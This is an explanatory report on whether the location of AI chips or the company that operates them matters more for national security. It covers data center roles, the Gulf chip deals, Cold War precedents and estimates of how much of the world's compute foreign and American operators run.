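# Does Where AI Chips Sit or Who Runs Them Matter More for National Security?

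## What are a data center's location, owner, operator and customer?

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the chips that provide it. Most compute for advanced AI is in data centers, industrial buildings that hold thousands of servers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. Governments now treat compute as a national security matter because the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of it and only a few companies design and make the best chips. Governments disagree about whether the country where the chips are located or the company that runs them matters more for security.

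AI chips are often located in one country and run or rented by companies from another. In November 2026 Chinese AI companies were trying to rent capacity on chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, at data centers outside China, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026). Suppose a developer in Beijing rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company. Malaysian police can enter the building, and the American company can close the account. But the developer decides what the chips compute, and may already have copied the results to China, so it is unclear which government controls the chips.

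*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 775 data center projects outside the United States, points out that the host country, the operator's home country and the users' countries can all claim legal authority over the same facility, each on its own grounds. A claim gives a government control only to the extent that the government can enforce it, the company cooperates and existing international agreements permit it. It therefore helps to look first at what each party can do physically or technically, before turning to the law.

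### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor for the parallel arithmetic that AI depends on. The usual type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed for computer graphics. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of these chips, training and inference, in its glossary. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the learned numbers that shape its outputs, until the model recognizes patterns in a set of examples. Inference uses the trained model to produce an answer or an image from a user's input. Because the weights can be stored as files, anyone who copies those files has the model.

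*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that inference benefits from being close to users, who are waiting for the answer, while training depends far less on location. Training and inference also differ in how long the customer needs the chips. Once training is finished, a developer can copy the weights out and stop using the site, but serving a model to the public requires working chips somewhere at all hours, so a cutoff would disrupt the service immediately.

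### Who can do what

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, divides a data center into the building with its supporting systems, the hardware inside, and the computing that the hardware provides. One company may own all three. Alternatively, a landlord may house the servers of a cloud company, which rents them over the internet to customers who own nothing on the site. The landlord's business is called colocation, and Pilz and Heim roughly estimate that colocation buildings held 30 to 50% of all data center hardware in 2023.

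The host state is the country where the building stands. Its officials can send in police or soldiers, seize servers, refuse permits and stop spare parts at customs. They can also order the grid company to cut the power, but this does not stop the chips immediately. Batteries carry the load for the first few minutes, as Pilz and Heim describe, and then diesel generators start, so a government that wants the chips off also has to stop the fuel deliveries or put someone inside. The host cannot read the data on a seized drive if the data is encrypted and the keys are abroad.

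The owner of the building is responsible for the space, power and cooling. According to the law firm BCLP (2026), data center tenants now expect at least 99.999% uptime for power and cooling, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. A landlord can lock the doors, let the halls overheat or refuse to renew the lease, but has no login to the tenant's machines. In *The Landlord Question*, an analysis of Saudi Arabia's plans, Marks applies the same division to a whole country, which supplies the building, power and lease while "the tenant brings the chips, models, and customers". Marks also raises the question, which no lease has settled, of whose law governs the weights of a model that a foreign company trains there.

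Someone else may own the chips. The owner can sell them, pledge them to a lender or ship them away when a contract ends. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are small enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. Owning the chips does not determine who uses them during the contract. *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) distinguishes paying for a facility from deciding what happens inside it. In Yu's Indonesian case, two Singaporean banks arranged rupiah financing with the Indonesia Investment Authority for a campus that Singapore-headquartered DayOne is developing. An outsider cannot tell from these facts who will hold the passwords to the servers.

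The operator is the company that runs the data center or its cloud service day to day. The largest cloud operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Operators exercise control mainly through what S&P Global calls the control plane, the software that manages the machines, directs the flow of data and enforces policies. With administrator credentials, an operator can open and close accounts, reassign chips from one customer to another, and install or withhold updates. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines control of infrastructure as the ability to observe the system, make decisions, validate them and act on them. The operator fits that definition better than the building's owner does.

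*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviews the data that cloud companies already collect for billing and maintenance, and concludes that an operator can probably tell a large training run from large-scale inference and can add up how much compute each has used. The operator cannot check what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. An operator can still cut off a customer without understanding the customer's work.

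The data center industry uses "operator" both for a company that runs a facility and for one that provides cloud services from it. Richardson and colleagues count either kind, but leave out companies that only lent money or supplied hardware. Their starting list includes both Amazon's cloud arm and Equinix, which Pilz and Heim rank as the largest colocation company. Equinix houses and cools other companies' servers. When different firms do the two jobs, "operator" here means the one with the administrator credentials, because that is the firm that matters for accounts and data.

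The customer rents the compute and chooses the workload, meaning which model to train, on what data, and who receives the result. It uses the hardware remotely, and Pilz and Heim remark that cloud customers usually do not know where the hardware is. A customer's nationality can also be hard to determine, because the account holder may be a subsidiary in one country whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters in another.

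The chip supplier has no presence at the data center, but it can refuse the next shipment, withhold spare parts and stop issuing software updates. S&P Global notes that vendors can also suspend or revoke commercial software licenses, sometimes because a government compels them. These measures mostly work slowly, since chips already installed keep running for a while. A supplier can also restrict whom the data center serves. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips will no longer supply neoclouds, which are firms that rent out AI computing capacity, if any of that capacity goes to Chinese companies. Nvidia itself had been less strict, refusing to supply customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms.

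### Five security aims

When a minister says that compute must be "secure" or "sovereign", it is often unclear what threat it must be protected against. AII's *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) says that buyers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on sovereign compute without an agreed definition of the term or a way to tell which kind of sovereignty they are getting. The word "security" is similarly ambiguous, because people in the debate use it for at least five different aims.

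Denial means keeping compute from a rival, whether the rival would buy, smuggle or rent the chips. Assured access means that a state's own hospitals, army and companies can keep computing even if another government wants them to stop. A third aim is to protect weights and data from theft, tampering and unwelcome legal demands. Survival means that the service keeps running through a drone attack, a fire or a long power failure. Leverage is the ability to change others' behavior by granting or withdrawing compute.

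Security goals for data centers can conflict with one another. If an operator's government can cut off a host country's access to computing, it gains leverage over the host but makes that access less certain. A state that has already denied a rival all access has little left to threaten it with. Copying a model to six sites helps it survive an attack on one of them, but also gives a thief six places to try to steal it from.

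Treating the aims as one also makes it harder to see which role a warning is about. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes Yusuf Mahmood of the think tank RAND, who expects model weights to be "significantly harder" to secure if American companies build abroad, which is a worry about protection. In the same article, Konstantin Pilz warns that Middle Eastern countries could give China cloud access to chips that never leave the region, which is a worry about denial. A host country could rent those chips to a Chinese company only if it or a friendly local firm also operated them, or took them over from the operator.

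### One data center, changed three ways

A hypothetical 20-megawatt data center sits on the Portuguese coast. Pilz and Heim estimate that this much power could run about 16,000 H100s. A Canadian pension fund owns the building and the chips, and an American cloud company operates the site. A Japanese developer rents nine-tenths of the capacity to train and then serve a model, and Portuguese hospitals rent the rest. The US government regards China as its rival.

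If only the host changed, and the same building stood on the Gulf coast within reach of Iranian drones, survival would be affected most. Brookings recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the region in March 2026, and no clause in the operator's contract would have stopped them. Access would change too, because a different government could close the site and the Portuguese hospitals' records would be on foreign soil. Any leverage from hosting the site would pass from Portugal to the new host. The effect on the security of the weights is less certain. Mahmood and Pilz compare foreign sites with American ones, but Portugal was already foreign, so the answer depends on the two hosts' laws, their intelligence services and how well each polices insiders. Denial would hardly change while the American company still chose the customers, except that someone might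 physically remove the chips.

If the data center is back in Portugal but a Portuguese cloud company runs it, the hospitals no longer depend on an American firm's willingness to serve them. Washington loses the leverage it had through an American operator, and Lisbon gains leverage. Denial now depends on whether the Portuguese company checks its customers, and on what the chip supplier and the American export license require. The Japanese developer has to trust new administrators with its weights. Their skill may matter as much as their nationality, since Heim and colleagues point out that large providers spend heavily on security and spread the cost over many clients, which a small national firm may be unable to match. The building is as strong as before, but a hyperscaler could move the hospitals' work to another of its sites after a fire, and a company with one building could not. On the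 other hand, an American operator can attract attacks. According to Brookings, Iranian state media gave support for US military and intelligence operations as the reason for striking the Bahrain site.

In the last case, the American operator returns and a Chinese developer replaces the Japanese one. For Washington, denial has failed on nine-tenths of the site, though no chip has moved. A US rule was meant to close this gap from November 19, 2026, by requiring licenses for data centers abroad that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power, as Stan reports. Washington has gained some leverage, since the American company could stop the training run halfway, but it loses much of that once the developer has copied the finished weights to China. Protection is now Beijing's problem, because American administrators could steal the Chinese weights on the machines. The Japanese developer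 must find computing power elsewhere, while the hospitals notice no difference. The Portuguese government may not notice the change either, because the building draws about as much power as before. It has no sure way of learning that the main customer has changed unless it has secured a right to audit the site, which Yu thinks any host needs to enforce what investors promised.

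## How have historians and policy analysts framed the choice?

Chris Miller, who teaches international history at Tufts University, wrote *Chip War* (2022) about the struggle to control semiconductors. He opens a 2024 Financial Times essay on what might follow that struggle by calling the data centers that train AI "the factories of the future" and saying he expects control over them to matter politically as well as economically. OODA Loop's *The global chip war could turn into a cloud war* reproduces the essay's opening.

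The essay starts from Washington's export controls, which had barred China from buying the best chips. Miller found it unsurprising that other countries now wanted AI data centers on their own soil, to be sure of access. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were investing heavily, Kazakhstan wanted to train models in Kazakh, and both American and Chinese companies were building in Malaysia. According to Lider's *The global race in chip development*, a summary of the essay, American cloud companies wanted this business and American diplomats wanted them to win it, since a country that relies on an American cloud has less use for Chinese technology. Huawei was expanding its own cloud business to compete. After fighting over who could buy chips, governments might next fight over whose cloud other countries used.

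Miller's example was a data center in Kenya. The White House announced in May 2024 that Microsoft would build it, but did not mention Microsoft's partner, G42, an Emirati company whose past work with Chinese technology firms worried people in Washington. Miller expected the safeguards that Washington demanded from Microsoft and G42 to become a template for later projects abroad.

His later remarks are relevant to the choice between location and operator but don't settle it. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a panel about the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule, he mostly asked questions. When the host worried that the rule would hold back other countries' economies, Miller asked whether broad access to American models over the internet didn't answer that concern. In a July 2025 interview that TBPN Digest (2025) summarizes, he predicted tighter regulation of large compute purchases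 within two years. The November 2026 US licensing rule for data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies fits that forecast.

In February 2026 Miller told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that the main concern about semiconductors today is access, but that in the future it will be trust. According to *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026), he was speaking of foreign-made technology that can process data or communicate on its own, and he asked who writes its software and who sends the updates. In a data center, those questions concern the operator more than the location. He also told the Brazilian outlet NeoFeed that the value of data centers lies with the people who use them and not only with those who house them. But he was advising Brazil on how to earn more than hosting fees from its cheap energy, so the remark doesn't support either side of the security debate.

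### The Soviet supercomputers

Miller cites a Cold War precedent for controlling computers on someone else's territory. He writes that the United States allowed supercomputer exports to the Soviet Union only for weather forecasting, not nuclear simulations. The Soviets had to accept permanent foreign monitors and hand over data from the machines for American intelligence to analyze.

They had reasons to accept such terms. A census in January 1970 counted about 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union and 62,500 in the United States, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing. Soviet engineers had spared no expense on the BESM-6, which came close to the best Western computers. But the factories built only about 350 over 20 years, and these went mainly to rich laboratories and military bases.

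The monitoring may have fallen short despite the strict terms. Checking the jobs on a machine may catch a forbidden simulation, but it cannot stop engineers from studying how the machine was built. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, describes a US-led embargo under which the Soviets bought and stole computer technology instead of creating it. Leese, a captain in the US Navy, also argues that academic and economic cooperation during détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s, gave the Soviets technology with both civilian and military uses. This criticism covers the policy as a whole, and the supercomputer sales may have gone better than the rest. But it gives reason to doubt that monitoring a machine's use controlled everything the buyer gained from it.

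In those supercomputer sales, Washington let the machines go abroad but tried to keep control of what they computed. The comparison with cloud computing works well for the technology. The same supercomputer could forecast storms or model a warhead, and Miller points out that an AI system may improve a food delivery app or direct a drone strike. An inspector who counts the chips learns little about how they are used, so the supplier has to monitor the computing itself.

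The comparison is weaker on the question of who runs the computers. The Soviet state was host, operator and customer at once, so the precedent cannot show which of those roles matters most. A modern equivalent would be selling Nvidia servers to a ministry in Beijing and posting inspectors in the building. If Microsoft runs the cloud service in Kenya, its staff can close an account from another continent, which gives them much more control than a visiting inspector would have.

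AI work is also harder to check. A specialist who sees the data can probably tell a weather forecast from a nuclear simulation. But a developer with permission to train a model that finds damaged crops in satellite photos could later adapt it to find tanks, and the permitted training would have produced most of the capability the supplier feared. And few governments today would give American intelligence the records that their hospitals and ministries process, since keeping such records out of foreign hands is one reason to want a domestic data center.

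During the Cold War, the Soviets could not log in from Moscow to a computer in Minnesota, so a supplier that kept a machine at home usually kept it from Soviet users. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud* and was then at RAND, said on a ChinaTalk panel that AI chips differ from missiles because people can use them remotely. An American cloud company can keep every chip in Ohio and still serve a customer in Beijing.

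### The case for keeping compute close

American officials disagreed about this well before the 2025 Gulf deals. CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024) describes "deep ambivalence" inside the Biden administration over exporting AI technology, and over Microsoft's $1.5 billion deal with G42 in particular. The Trump administration then considered letting Saudi Arabia and the UAE have hundreds of thousands, or even millions, of advanced AI chips.

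In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, published in Foreign Policy a few days before President Trump visited the Gulf, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued against moving American AI to the region. Both were fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They compared the plan to Russia's sale of Alaska in 1867 for $7.2 million. Alaskan oil has since brought the state more than $180 billion, and they feared that Washington would also give up an asset before it understood its value.

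Part of their argument is about trust, since unlimited exports would leave the technology "at the whims of autocratic regimes" with expanding ties to China. Another part would hold even if the Gulf governments were friendly and every operator American. Chips were scarce, so each one sent to the Gulf was unavailable to developers in the United States. And even if Washington let only American companies build there, each would feel pressure to use the region's cheap energy and capital because its competitors were doing so. The industry would move abroad through sensible business decisions, and the United States would come to depend on the region as it had depended on Middle Eastern oil.

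Supporters of the Gulf deals replied that America did not have enough electricity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called that worry overblown. They argued that regulators could speed up permits at home, and that Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway had plenty of energy and were far more reliable partners. They also did not expect the Gulf states to get a better offer from Beijing, because China could not make enough advanced chips for itself.

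Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant on the ChinaTalk panel, drew a similar conclusion from the history of chip factories. He feared that in ten years Americans would wonder how their AI had ended up in a desert. Taiwan, South Korea, China and Singapore had paid companies billions to build chip factories there, and the US share of semiconductor manufacturing fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20%. Washington then had to spend billions to recover.

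The comparisons with oil and chip factories are both weak because AI chips are soon replaced. Oil stays in the ground until someone pumps it, and a chip factory builds up skills that are hard to move. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that data center operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years. At that rate, the chips that reached Abu Dhabi in 2025 will be due for replacement by about 2031. The buildings, power supply and trained staff last longer. The fear of lasting dependence therefore makes most sense if companies keep installing new chips at the same foreign sites, and Washington could stop licensing those chips.

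In the 2025 essay, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also concede that limited sales pose fewer risks, especially sales to Gulf data centers that American technology companies operate. They would have accepted a deal in which American companies built some sites with local partners such as G42 but kept their largest and most advanced operations elsewhere. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors, write their own export control laws and let Americans verify how their systems were being used. Their argument starts from where the chips sit, but the terms of their deal depend heavily on who runs the site and how big it is.

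### The case for American operators abroad

The Trump administration announced AI partnerships with both Gulf states about a week after the essay appeared. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the Emirati agreement contained "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had given the wider reason in April, when he said that "it is not enough to seek to protect America's technological lead" and that the country also had a duty to promote it. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, quotes both men and argues more fully for American companies supplying compute to the world.

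Much of that argument rests on a comparison with the dollar. In 2012 the United States used its influence over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, to cut off Iranian banks, and many observers credit this with bringing Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement. CNAS expects AI to offer similar leverage. If foreign companies and ministries rely on American providers for computing, those providers can set rules on acceptable use, security and monitoring. On the ChinaTalk panel, Heim also compared cloud computing to banking, because customers get access on demand from a provider that can cut it off.

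CNAS also wants American companies to supply data centers to other countries before Chinese companies do. It cites Huawei as a warning. Huawei sold telephone network equipment around the world before the United States and its allies grasped the risk, and analysts then concluded that nobody can fully protect a 5G network from the vendor that supplies it. Removing the equipment has been slow and expensive. BT, the British telecoms company, estimated its cost at about $646 million over five years, and the US Congress added $3 billion in late 2024 for American carriers. Data centers are at least as costly to replace, so whoever supplies a country first may stay for decades.

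CNAS (2023) pointed out that developers barred from buying chips can get around a sales ban by smuggling them or legally renting them in the cloud. To address this, Heim proposed governing computing power instead of individual chips. A seller loses track of a chip once it ships, but a cloud company can supervise its customers because it deals with them every day and can check who they are and what they use.

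American operators have not always done that checking. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the same panel that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. TBPN Digest notes that US cloud providers face far weaker identity-check requirements than banks do, and in May 2026 Carnegie Endowment (2026) still described the cloud as "a largely unregulated channel" to China. Washington can instruct American operators to turn customers away, but until it does, the operators' nationality does not keep anyone out.

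A European minister could also read the Huawei story as a warning about Microsoft. If no one can protect a system from its vendor, a country that lets an American company run its compute is exposed to both that company and the US government. CNAS reports that this worry is already widespread. The Dutch parliament has passed motions for a national cloud under Dutch control, and the European Commission wrote in April 2025 that "excessive dependence on non-EU infrastructure" could bring economic security risks. When the US rule left Poland out of the group of countries with free access to chips, Poland's deputy prime minister called it incomprehensible. CNAS recommends technical methods that would protect partners' data from the provider, but these would not stop a provider from cutting off a customer's service.

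CNAS makes exceptions to its own argument. It wants the frontier of AI training to stay in the United States and among its closest allies, with American companies supplying less powerful compute to everyone else. It also asks what would happen if the UAE built enough capacity to overtake the United States and no longer needed American partners. For joint projects with Emirati money in poorer countries, it calls for "sufficient U.S. ownership" so that someone maintains the safeguards. Ownership would ensure this only if it came with the right to choose or supervise the operator.

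### Both, or neither

Phillips-Robins and the other location-first author returned to the subject in June 2026 with Teddy Tawil. They now wrote that wherever the compute is, "it still matters who owns it". Their example, like Miller's, is a Microsoft data center in Kenya. They seem to include operation in ownership, because they call the site "largely foreign-operated infrastructure". They argue that Kenya would not automatically control models trained there and would still need foreign chips, and that a model running locally would fall behind without updates from the provider.

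Yet they think that a host country gains powers it would not have if it bought the same service from abroad. It can make the cloud company work with local partners, keep certain data in the country and pay tax. It can also inspect the site, and it has more bargaining power with a company that has already spent billions there. They compare this to the power of oil exporters. A country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real damage if others believed it might take that share offline. In 2025, two of them had described this from the American side, as a dependence to avoid.

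They had also changed their view of American capacity. In 2025 they thought that easier permits would let companies build at home, with allies as a fallback. By 2026 they believed that the United States "cannot build the AI future alone", because electricity was short, local opposition to data centers was growing and many foreign customers would need compute nearby. They still advised against relying heavily on the Gulf, where Iran had struck Amazon's sites that March, and proposed a loose coalition of democracies instead.

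They also estimated the financial side of the choice by modeling a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. The UAE ranked first. The site was worth about 3.5% more there than in the United States, mainly because a typical project took around 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. For an American site worth about $10 billion over its life, each year of delay cost roughly $550 million. In a scenario with a long war, the UAE fell to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States. They call these conclusions tentative because much of the real data is secret. If the conclusions are roughly right, the Gulf's commercial advantage is small, and an American ally could match it by approving and connecting projects a few months faster.

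Brookings objected in August 2026 that people were asking the wrong question. American AI infrastructure is already abroad and will remain there, it argued, so governments need to decide "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions and under what conditions". In this framing, the risk depends on whether an American hyperscaler or a foreign company runs the site, but also on what kind of work it does there and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. Brookings is most concerned about sites that develop frontier models, and it counts inference for research as part of that development.

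An American company that serves a finished chatbot to customers in Dubai would therefore face a different test from one that trains its next model there. Technical, contractual or diplomatic measures might make some of the risks acceptable. Brookings excludes the risk of physical attack from bargaining, because no agreement with a host country can guarantee that a building will survive one. The paper sets an agenda for nine months of research, partly funded by Google's philanthropic arm, and does not yet assign workloads to countries.

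The other analysts had already begun to distinguish between workloads. CNAS wanted to keep frontier training close and let lesser work go abroad, while Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to keep the largest operations out of the Gulf. These distinctions are hard to maintain, however. Heim observed in early 2025 that training and deployment were becoming difficult to separate, because models gave better answers when given more computing time. An operator could also have trouble telling inference for a research team from inference for paying customers.

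A limit on chip numbers also goes out of date. CNAS cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a company could train an equally capable model with a quarter of the chips after 16 months. Officials who wanted to keep Emirati companies exactly one generation behind would have to keep recalculating the cap to account for this gain and for the growth of the largest American training runs.

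### Facts that would settle part of the argument

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much American dominance is good for other countries. Others are factual, and new evidence has already changed a few of them.

Analysts disagree about how well China could supply the countries that Washington turns away. CNAS says that strict controls push buyers toward Beijing, and cites the Digital Silk Road, China's program of building digital infrastructure abroad, as proof that governments will take inferior technology when better technology is too expensive or complicated to get. But China's exports are limited by how many chips it has. Goodrich said in early 2025 that nobody had found a data center outside China with Chinese-made chips equal to even 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Chinese production of AI chips was 1 to 4% of the American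 figure in 2025 and would be 1 to 2% in 2026. If so, Washington can for now set demanding terms without losing many customers. CNAS's argument is stronger for the longer run, because China has put nearly $100 billion into its national chip fund and its factories may eventually catch up.

The analysts also differ on how much capacity the United States can add at home, and how soon. Both depend on power grids and local politics. If typical American projects were nine months faster, the United States would overtake the UAE in the Carnegie ranking, and if they were a year slower, it would drop to fifth. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, November 30, 2026) offered global partnerships as the solution, while urging American companies and officials to rebuild trust in AI at home. The Gulf could not host all the capacity that the United States fails to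 build. Its states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about a fifth of the US total, and AI data centers worldwide may need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

The hardest fact to establish is what happens when a host government and an American operator disagree. Advocates of American-run sites assume that the operator can keep control of its accounts and model weights in a foreign jurisdiction. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that no amount of American technology or investment would make the Gulf states "fully trustworthy partners", and Brookings adds that even close allies may have laws that force companies to disclose data or change how they operate. The most useful evidence would be a case where a host ordered an American company to open its systems and the company refused.

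## How much of the world's compute is run by foreign companies?

A host government can order a foreign company to open its systems only if the company runs a data center in that country. To find out how common that is, Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for data center projects outside the United States and found 775 projects in 123 of them. Their list includes ordinary data centers, supercomputers and national clouds, some running and some only planned, with a combined investment of $360 billion. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf announcements of 2025.

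### Who runs the 775 projects

The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", giving data centers, supercomputers, sovereign clouds and partnerships with large companies as examples. They checked every entry by hand, and searched Google and industry databases when Perplexity found nothing clear. The phrase "sovereign compute" probably made the search more likely to find a ministry's new supercomputer than a private server hall that nobody advertised.

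The search for operators started with a list of 26 well-known companies, ten American, twelve Chinese and only four from other countries. A small Indian or Korean operator could therefore be identified only if it was named in coverage of its own project, so some domestic operators probably ended up in the "unknown" row.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI project value |
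|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, other than Chinese | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but these made up almost half of the value because they were much larger than average. Operators from third countries ran more projects than Chinese operators did, but these were so small that their value rounds to zero. Among projects with an American or Chinese operator, the Americans had all the value in 26 countries and the Chinese had all of it in eight, mostly in Africa and South Asia. The two shared the value only in Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

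Richardson and colleagues write that foreign companies operated about 53% of the value. They seem to have added the American 48% to the Chinese 5%, but Chinese companies operated only 1% outside China. The rest was inside China, where they are domestic. The foreign share should therefore be about 49%, and the domestic share about 15% instead of 11%. This correction barely weakens the paper's argument that a country that pays for a data center at home often gets a foreign operator, because foreign companies still run a little over three-quarters of the value where the operator is known.

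### How far American reach extends

The same data can show how much of the world's compute the US government could try to regulate, either because the chips are on American soil or because an American company runs them elsewhere. Richardson and colleagues took the first part from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*, which put 54% of capacity in the United States at the end of 2024. That leaves 46% abroad, and they assumed that American companies run 48% of it:

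0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

Using the 56% figure for AI projects gives 80%. Both results treat every project with an unknown operator as beyond American reach, which is surely too strict. If the value of those projects splits the same way as the value of projects with known operators, the American share abroad is 48 out of 64, or 75%, and the total rises to about 88%. For AI projects, the American share is 56 out of 75, also 75%. The American share may therefore look higher for AI projects only because news reports named their operators more often.

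The 88% is probably too high, however. Amazon and Microsoft publicize their projects and were on the starting list, so the share of American companies is likely to be lower among the unknown operators than among the known ones. Some of the projects were still being planned and may not have had an operator.

The missing Chinese data matters more. Synergy estimated that China had about a third of the capacity outside the United States, or roughly 15% of the world total. But Chinese companies working in China account for only about 4% of the value in the dataset, so the calculation applies an American share drawn mostly from other countries to a large amount of Chinese capacity. If Chinese companies run everything in China, about 31% of world capacity is left outside the United States and China. American companies run half of the dataset's value once those Chinese projects are removed, which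 brings the American share of world capacity to about 70%. If the unknown projects again split like the known ones, American companies run 80% of the remainder and about 79% of world capacity. The paper's 76% falls inside this range, but partly because two errors offset each other.

Planned projects add more uncertainty because some will never open. The press reported delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers for 12% of the projects, and for 30% of those in Malaysia. If the abandoned projects were mainly large American ones, the estimated American share is too high.

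Investment is also a crude measure of compute, because it covers land, concrete and labor as well as chips, and prices differ between countries. A hyperscaler with bulk discounts may get more chips for its money than a ministry does, which would make the American share too low. The share could also be too high, because the weighted figures exclude the many projects that disclosed no investment. Hyperscalers tend to announce large round sums, while a government laboratory may never publish its budget.

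The 54% also covers only the data centers of 19 large cloud and internet companies, and it measures electrical capacity, although Richardson and colleagues call it a share of worldwide compute capacity. Large cloud and internet companies like these had 44% of all data center capacity in early 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*. Much of that capacity powers servers that store files or serve web pages and have no AI chips.

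For AI, the American share by location is higher. The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China, which leaves about 10% for all other countries combined. If American companies run 56% of that 10%, then about 80% of the world's AI compute is either in the United States or run by American companies abroad. Nearly 75 percentage points of that total are in the United States, and only five or six are abroad.

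Foreign-run sites may hold less than a tenth of the world's AI compute, assuming that foreign companies run little of the compute inside the United States or China. But they can hold most of the compute in a host country such as Chile or Kenya.

### Three ways to count a country's compute

Counting compute by operator leaves out who supplied the chips. American companies operated, owned, funded or supplied hardware for projects that made up 93% of the AI investment that Richardson and colleagues recorded. All AI projects with disclosed GPUs used American designs, including those that no American company operated.

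*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) counts compute at three levels: how much of it is on a country's territory, which country the data center companies come from, and which country the chip vendors come from. The abstract describes the second level as ownership, but the companies counted are cloud providers, which are operators in the sense used in this report.

The study covers nine providers with about 70% of the global market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). The study counts cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centers that customers select as a single location. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found 225 regions, and that 132 of them, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Of those countries, 24 had chips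 suitable for training, while the other nine had chips suited only to inference.

The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the count by provider, and Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* gives the results for chip vendors.

| | AI regions on its territory | AI regions its companies run worldwide | Domestic AI chip vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 | Yes |
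| China | 22 | 39 | Yes |
| European Union | 27 | 6 (all European providers) | No |

The European Union has the most cloud regions on its territory, with 27, one more than the United States. But European companies rank a distant third as providers. They run only six regions worldwide, so American or Chinese companies run at least 21 of the EU's 27. China has nearly as many regions on its territory as the United States, but Chinese companies run less than half as many as American companies do. China is one of only two countries with its own chip vendor, but American chipmakers supply more than 95% of the world's AI accelerators.

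Brazil's standing changes even more. By territory, it leads South America because no other country there hosts an AI region in the study. But it has nothing at the second level, because none of the nine providers is Brazilian, and nothing at the third.

These counts imply that foreign companies run at least 78 of the 132 regions worldwide, or 59%. American companies can run at most 26 regions at home and Chinese companies at most 22, and European companies run six in total. The 59% share is much higher than the tenth or less that the AI cluster figures suggest, because a region with a few racks of old chips counts as much as the largest one in Virginia.

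An earlier census by the same team shows that counting regions can be misleading. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted 27 regions with GPUs in China and 22 in the United States. But eight of the American regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, and no Chinese region did. Cloud providers would not disclose how many chips each region had, but the researchers' interviewees generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere.

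The study also omits private clusters, government supercomputers and small local clouds, where domestic operators are more common. One example in CNAS's index is Adastra2, a French supercomputer partition. A French public body owns it, a French computing center in Montpellier runs it, and its 112 accelerators come from the American company AMD. An Emirati government department sponsors the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, but Oracle operates it, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The index counts both projects as "sovereign AI", though France has control at two of the three levels and Abu Dhabi mainly at the first.

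Hawkins and colleagues think that which level matters most depends on what a government wants. Hosting data centers can make a country's supply of compute more secure, but it also uses local electricity, water and land.

### The newest figures

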